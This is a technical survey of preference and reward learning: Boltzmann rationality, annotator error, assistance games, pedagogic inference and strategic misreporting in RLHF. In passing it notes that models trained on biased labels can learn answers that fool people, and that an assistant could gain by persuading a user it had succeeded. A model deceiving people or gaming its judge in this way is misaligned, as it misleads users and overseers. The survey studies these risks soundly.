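| Assumed β | Probability of "price" after a wrong pick | Average surprise |
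|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.73 |

A system that underestimates β learns slowly, but one that badly overestimates it does worse than if it had ignored her, because it trusts each mistake too much. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when someone makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore recommend erring on the low side.

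A fitted β can also compensate for some systematic biases. In one test, simulated demonstrators were short-sighted and overly influenced by the most intense moments of an experience. On a scale where 0 means acting on the true reward function and 1 means acting at random, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one, and 0.05 when the system knew the exact biases. The last two figures are too uncertain to show a clear difference.

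Fitting β did not help with optimism, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best β varied from one goal to another, so an estimate from a known goal did not carry over to an unknown one. With extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model fit the behaviour well, but about equally well under every reward function, so the system couldn't identify the correct one.

The method also assumes that people adopt the goal they are given and pursue it about as reliably as their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to arrange. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved what the system learned from their demonstrations on a slippery grid. It made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly.

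### When a bias reveals more than rationality

A single β treats every error as noise, but a bias can be informative if the system knows about it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight kinds of imperfect planning, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small, randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions. The system was given the correct model of each kind. For every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses, at least one level of irrationality let the system infer the reward function more accurately than it could from a perfectly rational person.

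A simulated driver who has to merge into traffic shows why. There were four possible reward functions, so the system needed 2 bits to identify the right one:

| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Information gained, in bits |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.01 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars regardless of her preferences. The more short-sighted drivers did too, except those who cared a lot about speed, who left the road to overtake. Their worse driving therefore revealed how much they cared about speed. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task.

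The benefit disappears if the system has the wrong model of the person's errors. When it assumed Boltzmann errors but the person was biased in some other way, its estimates could be worse than if it had observed nothing. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a large one further away. A system that assumes she considered both will infer that she doesn't value the large one much.

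An approximate model was often enough to avoid the worst of this. A system given the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one with a Boltzmann model of errors, as did a system that modelled the wrong form of short-sightedness. These results come from simulations, where the researchers know the true reward function and can choose the bias. Real people have several biases at once, some of which nobody has described yet.

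### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person will be exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. Hong and colleagues prove that it can when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is very far from the one the system infers.

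For example, suppose travellers rate a trip on a slider with a billion positions, and the model spreads each person's answers over a wide range. The model leaves out one habit of people who hate travelling, which is that once in a thousand times they choose one exact position in the range that enthusiasts normally use. The model is wrong about only 0.1% of their answers, but it underestimates their probability of choosing that position by a factor of about a million. If the system receives only that answer, it will mistake a person who hates travelling for an enthusiast.

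The quirk has to coincide with the very answer the system receives, and Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. They also prove a more reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour

Here the system describes the reward function by a few numbers, and the error is the distance between the inferred and true numbers. The result requires that, as these numbers vary, the logarithm of each action's probability has a single peak and curves downwards from it at a rate of at least c. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never make a person who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.05, the average squared error is at most 0.1, and halving the model's divergence halves that limit.

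The limit held in simulations of people who were short-sighted, misjudged their surroundings or were still learning the task. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed they were skilled pilots would infer the wrong landing target. As the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into the system's model, its estimate of the target steadily improved.

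This is consistent with the finding by Chan and colleagues that a wrong model can be worse than none. The Boltzmann model describes a very short-sighted person badly, so the limit allows a large error in the reward. A designer also can't calculate the limit for a real person, because the divergence depends on what the model predicts under that person's true reward function, which is unknown. Hong and colleagues warn that if their condition fails, the inference could be catastrophically wrong without anyone noticing.

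### Random and shared errors among raters

A developer who cannot model each annotator's biases might hope that they cancel out across many annotators. This works only if the errors are independent and most answers are right. The table shows how often the majority is wrong in three cases. In the last one, 90% of the questions are easy and raters get them wrong 10% of the time, while the other 10% are traps on which each rater has a 60% chance of favouring the worse answer:

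| Raters | 25% error on every question | 60% error on every question | Easy questions and traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 64.8% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 73.3% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 84.6% | 8.5% |

When raters share a tendency to favour the worse answer, for instance because it sounds more confident, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If a dataset mixes such questions with easy ones, where errors are random, more raters help at first by removing the random errors. After that, they mainly make the majority more likely to choose the worse answer on the questions where raters share the tendency. These remaining errors are more dangerous than random ones, because a language model trained on the labels can learn to produce answers that fool people.

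Agreement between raters doesn't show which case applies, because it stays the same if everyone reverses their answers. Two raters who independently get 25% of comparisons wrong will agree on 62.5% of them, and so will two who get 75% wrong. Raters who all share a misconception can agree on every comparison and get every one wrong.

Random errors can be measured by asking raters the same question twice. If a rater errs independently each time with probability e, she will contradict herself with probability 2e(1 − e). A contradiction rate of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%, provided she is right more often than not. Discarding raters who contradict themselves is risky, because they may also differ systematically from the rest, as Ghafouri and colleagues found.

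To find shared errors, the developer needs some questions whose answers experts have checked. Suppose raters face the mixture of easy questions and traps, and each answer is an independent draw. They will contradict themselves on 21% of repeated questions, which suggests an error rate of about 12%. If that rate applied to every question, a majority of nine raters would be wrong on about 2 of every 1,000 checked questions. With the mixture, the experts would find about 74 errors per 1,000. The excess indicates shared error, and the developer can look for a common theme, such as a preference for longer answers. The developer can also vary the number of raters on the checked questions. If the majority's error rate stops falling or starts to rise as raters are added, more labels of the same kind will not help.

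Expert checks work best on questions of fact, such as whether a summary matches its source, although experts can share a misconception too. Using these checks also requires assuming whose answer counts as correct, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for. If the question is whether a reply is too blunt, the expert's answer may be just another preference, and raters who disagree may not be mistaken.

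## People who choose their signals in order to teach

The Boltzmann model scores each option only by its value to the person, not by what the system will infer from it. But people who know that a system is learning from them may choose a signal because it is informative. A traveller showing a new assistant how she books trips might open a page of night trains just so that the assistant sees her reject them. If the assistant treats this as ordinary browsing, it will conclude that she is interested in night trains.

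### One word and several ways to hear it

Suppose a traveller wants either speed alone or both speed and quiet, and the system gives each a probability of 0.5. She can send one word, and she sends "fast", which is true of both wishes, while "quiet" is true only of the second.

A listener that considers only whether the word is true still gives each wish a probability of 0.5. A listener that uses pragmatic inference also considers why she chose "fast" when other words were available. If she had wanted quiet too, she could have said "quiet", which would have ruled out speed alone. Suppose she picks each true word in proportion to the probability that the first listener would then give to her real wish. If she wants speed alone, only "fast" is true, so she always says it. If she wants both, "fast" would leave that listener at 0.5 and "quiet" would take it to 1, so she says "fast" one time in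 three. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants speed alone is then 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

She may not be choosing her words so carefully. If she picks at random among the true ones, she says "fast" half the time when she wants both, and the correct probability is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67. The listener at 0.75 is then overconfident. The table shows how much this matters, using the average surprise in bits once she has said "fast". It includes a keener teacher, who says "fast" only one time in nine when she wants both:

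| What the listener assumes | Probability of speed alone | Surprise if she picks at random | Surprise if she teaches | Surprise if she teaches keenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the word is true | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| She picks at random | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| She teaches | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| She teaches keenly | 0.90 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

When a person isn't trying to teach, an AI system that assumes she is teaching a little does almost no worse than one that assumes she isn't. But if it assumes she is teaching a lot, it does worse than if it had ignored her choice of word.

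### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats value alignment as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. At each step, both see the state of the world, both can act, and each sees what the other did. They receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each one she might have. The person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though the rules require neither, because the robot can earn more reward for both of them once it knows what she wants.

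The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour and assumes that she performs the task as well as she can, as if the robot were not there. The following example shows why she might not. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

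Suppose θ is 0.49, so she prefers staples very slightly. If she acts only for herself, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns that θ is below one half, estimates it at 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

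Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) in total, while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 for any θ. She therefore does better by making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone acting only for herself would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot crossing a grid, with rewards that depended on its position relative to three or ten known points. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. While steering, the person either collected as much reward as possible or taught the robot by giving up some reward to take a route that revealed more about the rest of the map. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot had lower regret and a more accurate estimate of the reward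 function when the person taught, and the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. On a map with two rewarding areas, the person who maximized reward went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other, while the person who taught visited both.

The robot assumed in both cases that it was watching an expert do the task. A person can therefore teach a robot that doesn't expect a lesson, provided she knows, as the simulated teacher did, how it will interpret her actions. Teaching worked best when the robot expected her to be moderately reliable. Many reward functions can share the same best route, so if the robot expected perfection, she would have no way to tell it which one was hers.

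### A robot that expects a lesson

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a "pedagogic" person, who follows the Boltzmann formula but scores each action by how well she and the robot will do after the robot has drawn conclusions from it. A "pragmatic" robot assumes that she chooses this way and interprets her actions accordingly.

In their simulated kitchen, the person wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad. On her second turn she waits. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers soup and helps her finish it. A robot that reads her actions as ordinary cooking fails to infer this, even though she does exactly the same things. In a larger version with four recipes, all equally likely at first, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often the pair would cook the right one:

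| Pair | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person ignores the robot's inferences, robot expects this | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

Partnership helps little when the person is very erratic, but it more than doubles the success rate at a β of 5. However, these people are simulated, and their choices exactly follow the robot's model of them.

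### Misjudging whether the person is teaching

People may or may not be teaching, and the system can't always tell. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which mistake is worse. Their literal robot assumes that the person isn't teaching, as the listener at 0.67 does. Their pedagogic robot, which Fisac and colleagues would call pragmatic, assumes that she is.

They prove a ranking for every game in which the person and the robot share their payoff. The traveller's two words illustrate it. Here the average surprise also counts the times she says "quiet", which leaves neither listener in doubt:

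| Person | Listener | Average surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Expects teaching | 0.541 |
| Teaches | Doesn't expect it | 0.557 |
| Doesn't teach | Doesn't expect it | 0.689 |
| Doesn't teach | Expects teaching | 0.708 |

The proof compares neighbouring rows. The first row is at least as good as the second because a robot that expects teaching is the best partner for a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because teaching, by definition, does no worse with a literal robot than not teaching. The third is at least as good as the fourth because a literal robot is the best partner for someone who doesn't teach. So taking a teacher literally is never worse than reading lessons into the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching.

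This doesn't settle which robot to build, because the two mistakes involve different people, and the teacher helps either robot. In the table, the robot that expects teaching does 0.016 bits better than the literal robot if the traveller teaches and 0.019 bits worse if she doesn't, so it is the better choice on average if she is more than about 54% likely to be teaching. The case for the literal robot therefore depends on how people actually behave.

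Milli and Dragan used routes that 60 people took across a grid in an experiment by Ho and colleagues. Reaching the goal earned people 10 points, and stepping on a tile of each of three colours either was safe or lost them 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own routes. The others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's later points would be added to theirs. These people visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles to show the learner that they were safe.

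As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also inferred the reward function slightly more often than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. The literal model described 30% of these people better than the pedagogic model did. In simulations, a similar mix of people cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must have departed from the model in other ways that the study did not identify.

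Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of the teachers, one that mixed the two kinds of behaviour. This model predicted people's routes much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward function did not improve. The researchers suggest making robots that are easier to teach, which may mean simpler ones.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot on the grounds that a person may be unable to correct a literal one. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the only good move for the first shape is to put a block on the side. For the second shape, an L, putting the block on the side or on top is equally good. If the robot gives the first shape a probability of b and sees the person put a block on the side, literal inference raises that probability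 to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot assumes she is. With b at 0.5 this is 0.67, by the same calculation as for the word "fast". With b at 0.3 it is only 0.46, so the robot completes the L. The robot also completes the L if she puts the block on top, so nothing she can do will get her the first shape.

A pragmatic robot interprets the block on the side as a request for the first shape, because a person who wanted the L would have built upwards to make that clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when goals and actions can be matched unambiguously in this way, one round of this reasoning removes the robot's uncertainty in a single step and makes the best strategy easy to compute.

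The two papers use different standards of safety. If people place blocks without thinking about the robot, 0.46 is the correct probability, and the literal robot will be right more often. But people who want the first shape will never get it, however hard they try. This matters most when people have few ways to signal what they want, as with a robot arm that can interpret only pushes. A traveller who can type can get what she wants more easily, by adding "I don't mind noise".

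### The difficulty of computing a solution

In a general cooperative game where each player has private information, the time needed to find the best strategies can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is the person's reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the game reduces to a problem with a single planner who is uncertain about that function. But the planner must decide what the person would do under every reward function she might have. With five actions and ten reward functions, each step has 5¹⁰ possible plans, almost ten million.

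*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to remove this exponential factor by exploiting the fact that the person, unlike the robot, has full information. The method also allows for people who are not perfectly rational. But planning under uncertainty remains intractable in general, and for years researchers solved only games with a handful of possible goals.

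*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger game. A person builds a house in the video game *Minecraft* from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant can place and break blocks, and every correct action by either player earns a point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. An assistant trained with PPO learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong and lose points. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts what the person will do next and which type of block belongs at each location, so it never has to list whole houses. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the Go and chess program, then uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

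Training the assistant also requires a model of the person. In ten minutes, real players working alone completed 80% of a house. Simulated Boltzmann players, which pursued the goal almost optimally, completed nearly all of it, and the assistants trained with them were the least useful. A model that only imitated recordings of five people completed 41%. Combining imitation with planning produced a simulated player that completed 75%, and training with it produced the best assistants. With this player, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179.

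Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with this assistant, with an expert human, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. They rated the helpfulness of their partners from 1 to 5:

| Partner | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the others of the same kind. It had learned to apply a correction to more than the block that was broken, without anyone programming a theory of teaching into it. The comparison with imitation is less decisive than the ratings suggest, because the imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, which is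 hard to apply to this game because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to rate.

### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by persuading the user it had succeeded unless it also fooled the judge.

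*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to language models without further training. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's trouble in answering.

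Suppose the right trip is worth 10 points to the traveller who said "fast", the wrong one is worth 4, and having to answer a question takes away 1.7. A listener that is 67% sure she cares only about speed expects 8 points from booking at once and 8.3 from asking, so it asks. A listener that is 75% sure expects 8.5 from booking at once, so it doesn't ask. A listener that is overconfident about why she chose a word can therefore skip the question that would have exposed its mistake. If she can correct a wrong booking and lose only 3 points, the first listener should book at once too, because it expects to need the correction only one time in three.

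On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. But another language model played the users, so the scores don't show how well REVOIR predicts people. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) includes human participants, who work with a language-model partner on a construction task.

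### Conventions and how a mismatch shows

Even a system that could compute everything might settle on a different convention from the person. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a blue or a red button to make a robot fetch a blue or a red object. People usually match the colours, but mathematically it also works for each button to mean the other colour, as long as the person and the robot both use that convention. The best strategies in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game also depend on the person and the robot having coordinated in advance.

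A person and an AI assistant can lose much less while learning to work together if they agree on a code beforehand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a pair that interacts T times and measures their total shortfall against about 63% of the best achievable result. The shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4) without a shared code and as √T with one. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is a shortfall of 1,000 without a code and 100 with one.

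Most users will never agree on a code with their assistant, so the assistant has to predict the conventions they already have. This seems to require data from real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes assistants trained with language models that simulate users. Using a larger model as the simulator did not significantly improve the assistant when the model only role-played a user, but it did help when the model was first fine-tuned on real users' messages. AssistanceZero's useful models of the person also all drew on recordings of people. At present, learning people's habits looks like an easier way to secure the gains from partnership than assuming that people teach as a theory prescribes.

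The complaints a designer sees depend on the kind of mismatch. If the system expects teaching and the traveller is just talking, it will treat her omissions as deliberate. She says "fast", it stops showing her quiet trips, and she keeps having to correct it about things she never mentioned. If she is teaching and the system takes her literally, she will repeat herself or exaggerate, perhaps by rejecting ten noisy hotels in a row. If she and the system use opposite conventions, it will do the opposite of what she asked almost every time, which is easy to notice and can be fixed by swapping the meanings.

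To detect milder mismatches, the designer can give people a known wish, let them choose their words, and check how often the system is right when it reports 75% confidence. If it is right only 67% of the time, the difference will take a couple of hundred trials to show. Giving half of the participants a reason to teach, as Ho and colleagues did, would show whether this changes their choice of words. The test should include experienced users, because people learn what works with a particular system. An update that changes how the system interprets them can make what they have learned less effective. A jump in corrections from long-standing users but not from new ones would suggest this has happened.

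## People who misreport in order to change the outcome

A person teaching her own assistant wants it to understand her correctly. When several people share a system, its behaviour is a compromise between them, and one of them may prefer that it misunderstand her if that moves the compromise closer to her own view.

Suppose three colleagues share a booking system with one setting that runs from −1 (only price matters) to 1 (only comfort matters). Ana wants 0, Ben wants 0.1 and Carla wants 0.8. If the system averages their answers, the result is 0.3, and Carla can raise it to 0.37 by claiming to want 1. If the system uses the median, the middle answer, the result is 0.1 whether she reports 0.8 or 1. She could move the median only by reporting less than 0.1, which would take it further from what she wants. Economists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting.

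Averaging gives the others reasons to misreport too. Once Carla reports 1, Ana's best report is −1, and Ben can bring the average to exactly 0.1 by reporting 0.3. None of them can then get a result they prefer by changing only their own answer. The setting ends up at the value the median would have given, but the system has recorded extreme preferences for Ana and Carla that they don't hold.

Annotators who compare pairs of responses have no rating scale, but they can still exaggerate a preference by hiding their doubts. If an annotator would honestly pick one response 73% of the time and instead picks it 88% of the time, a system that uses the Boltzmann model estimates that the difference matters twice as much to her. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that when RLHF pools the answers of anonymous annotators, exaggerating in this way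 benefits the annotator for almost any preferences. However much she exaggerates, exaggerating slightly more would serve her better.

### How one annotator can distort RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a group of k annotators who each answer n comparisons that the developer chose in advance. Each annotator's reward function is a weighted sum of known features. Annotators' choices follow the Boltzmann model, but they may answer as if their weights were different. The developer wants the behaviour with the highest average reward across the group, while each annotator wants the behaviour that is best for her.

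The paper shows that people can manipulate two existing methods. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises the group's total reward while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose Dev cares only about low prices and Elif only about quiet. A guesthouse scores 0.5 on each feature, and a motel scores 0.75 on price and 0 on quiet. If both answer honestly, the guesthouse has a total of 1 and the motel 0.75, so the system books the guesthouse. If Dev pretends to dislike quiet as much as he likes low prices, his apparent reward from the guesthouse falls to 0 and the guesthouse's total falls to 0.5. The motel's total is still 0.75, so the system books the motel. Dev's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Elif's falls from 0.5 to 0.

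The same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of whoever is worst off and so gives people a reason to appear worse off than they are. Suppose Elif now gives price and quiet a weight of 0.5 each. The guesthouse is worth 0.5 to both her and Dev, and the motel is worth only 0.375 to her, so the system books the guesthouse if both answer honestly. If Dev pretends to dislike quiet, the guesthouse appears to be worth nothing to him, and the system books the motel to help him.

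In the worst case, one strategic annotator can destroy almost all of the group's total reward. Suppose ten annotators each get a reward of about 0.1 from option A and nothing from option B. An eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. Option B scores very highly on a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims to care about that feature as strongly as the method allows, his reported reward from B can slightly exceed the other ten's combined reward from A. The system then chooses B, and the group's true total falls from about 1 to 0.01.

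This attack works only if the honest annotators have weak preferences. In the example, each of them cares a tenth as strongly as the method permits. If they cared as much as the liar claims to, they would easily outvote him. A designer could prevent this particular attack by rescaling everyone's preferences to the same strength, but then the system could no longer distinguish a mild preference from an urgent need.

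### What a strategyproof method gives up

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method's total reward in the worst case is at most about 1/k of the best achievable, however much data it has.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. The theorem applies to deterministic voting rules that let voters rank the candidates in any order and can elect at least three different candidates. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets her favourite.

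Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any strategyproof RLHF method into a voting rule. Each candidate stands for something the system could do. A voter's favourite is worth 1 to her, her second choice slightly less than 1, and everything else almost nothing. Since annotators can't gain by misreporting their preferences under the RLHF method, voters can't gain by doing so under the voting rule. The method must therefore either follow one annotator's preferences or only ever choose between two fixed options.

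Both possibilities can lead to bad outcomes. The two fixed options may be nearly worthless to everyone. A dictator may insist on an option that everyone else ranks last, even though her second choice is their favourite. With ten annotators, the total value to them is then about 1 instead of almost 10.

Choosing the dictator at random does not help. Suppose ten travellers each have a different favourite hotel, which they value at 1. They all value an eleventh hotel at almost 1 and the other hotels at about 0. Whoever is chosen picks her own favourite, for a total value of about 1, while the eleventh hotel would have given almost 10.

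These are worst cases. If the annotators all agreed, obeying one of them would work as well as obeying all of them. The theorem also assumes that people can rank the options in any order. The median avoids the theorem in the example of Ana, Ben and Carla because each has an ideal setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this exception to design a method for many features. The system estimates each annotator's weights from her own comparisons, along with the range of weights that would fit those comparisons about equally well. It then takes the median weight for each feature across annotators. Because each annotator's weights are uncertain, many medians are possible, so the system chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result across them.

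Ignoring constants and logarithms, an annotator can gain at most

κ · √(d/n)

by misreporting, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she answers. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore halves the limit. Some incentive remains because errors in the estimate could give one of her weights the wrong sign, and she can guard against this by exaggerating. This does no harm to the paper's guarantee about the final result.

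The factor κ depends on how well the comparisons cover everything the system might do. Most guarantees for RLHF require good coverage only of the best behaviour. Here the comparisons have to cover the alternatives too, because a false report might push the system towards any of them.

The group's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

√(d/k) + c · k · √(d/n)

where c measures how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. With 10 features, 100 annotators, 10,000 comparisons each and c equal to 1, the terms are 0.32 and 3.2. To bring the second term down to the level of the first, every annotator would have to answer a million comparisons. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, because this is an upper limit.

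The √(d/k) term shrinks as annotators join because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the group grows. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 80% of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 20% give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.12, so including the feature would benefit the group overall, but the median stays at −0.1 however many annotators join.

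The most restrictive assumption is that the system can adjust every feature independently of the others. Each feature then becomes a separate vote on whether to have as much of it as possible or as little as possible, and only the sign of the median matters. Real systems usually face trade-offs, as the recommender with its limited screen space did, and with trade-offs the median is open to manipulation again. Suppose three people must choose between the guesthouse and the motel:

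| | Weight on price | Weight on quiet | Guesthouse | Motel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Elif | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Finn | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Median weights | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

If everyone answers honestly, the system books the guesthouse. If Dev claims not to care about quiet, the median weight on quiet falls to 0.2, the guesthouse's score falls to 0.45, and the system books the motel he prefers. If the system could find a hotel with the motel's price and the guesthouse's quiet, all three would want it and Dev would have no reason to lie.

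### When a person and the system's owner disagree

A single person can also have a reason to misreport. Suppose an employee asks her company's booking system for a hotel budget between €50 and €250. The company wants to grant exactly what the trip requires, and she always wants €10 more. If the system granted the figure she reported, she would add €10 to what the trip requires. If it subtracted €10 to compensate, she would add €20, so an exact figure from her can never be credible.

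*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this kind of situation, in which messages are free and the receiver cannot verify them. It proves that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges contains the true value. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

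In the standard example, every true value is equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the result and what it wants. The employee's €10 is 1/20 of the €200 range, and with a bias of that size she can credibly use at most three messages:

| What the trip requires | Budget the system grants |
|---|---|
| €50 to €77 | €63 |
| €77 to €143 | €110 |
| €143 to €250 | €197 |

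If her trip requires €77, she would like €87, which is halfway between budgets of €63 and €110, so she has no reason to prefer one message to the other. Below €77 she prefers the lower budget, and above it the higher one. The upper ranges have to be wider than the lower ones, because otherwise she would gain by claiming to be in the next range up.

In general, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the bias as a share of the whole range. Three messages could carry at most 1.58 bits, but because the ranges are unequal these three carry 1.40:

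| Bias | Messages, at most | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 2.55 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 1.40 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0 |

With a bias of 1/4, the employee would send the same message whatever her trip required, so the system learns nothing from it. A better interface would not help. She could type hundreds of bits into a text box, but they would be no more believable. To learn more, the company has to either reduce the conflict, for example by letting her keep part of what she saves, or check her claims against actual hotel prices.

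The figures in the table are also the best case. There is always another equilibrium in which the system ignores what she writes, so she has no reason to write anything informative.

### Honest disagreement and the Borda count

A system can serve people badly even if everyone answers honestly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study answers that depend on something the data does not record, such as who gave them. They prove that a standard reward model trained on the pooled answers ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally common.

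Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and two raters rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Wins against the others | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.60 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.70 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.20 |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although three of the five raters consider A the best. If the developer had left out C, A would have won by three votes to two, so the choice of which responses to compare can decide the outcome.

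The Borda count also rewards misreporting. If two of the raters who favour A falsely rank B last, B beats C only 60% of the time, so B's score falls to 0.50 and A wins. The false answers look the same as those of people who really dislike B.

Borda counts also give too little weight to minorities with strong needs. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. If 80% of users lose 0.1 by seeing the information and 20% gain 1, showing it is worth 0.12 per user on average, but the reward model still learns to score leaving it out higher.

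Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of analysing such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average reward. For example, if the low-income students gained only 0.3, showing the information would lower users' average reward by 0.02, yet every comparison would come out as before. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average reward if unrecorded differences add the same kind of random variation to every response, but that condition fails here because the grant matters far more to some students than to others.

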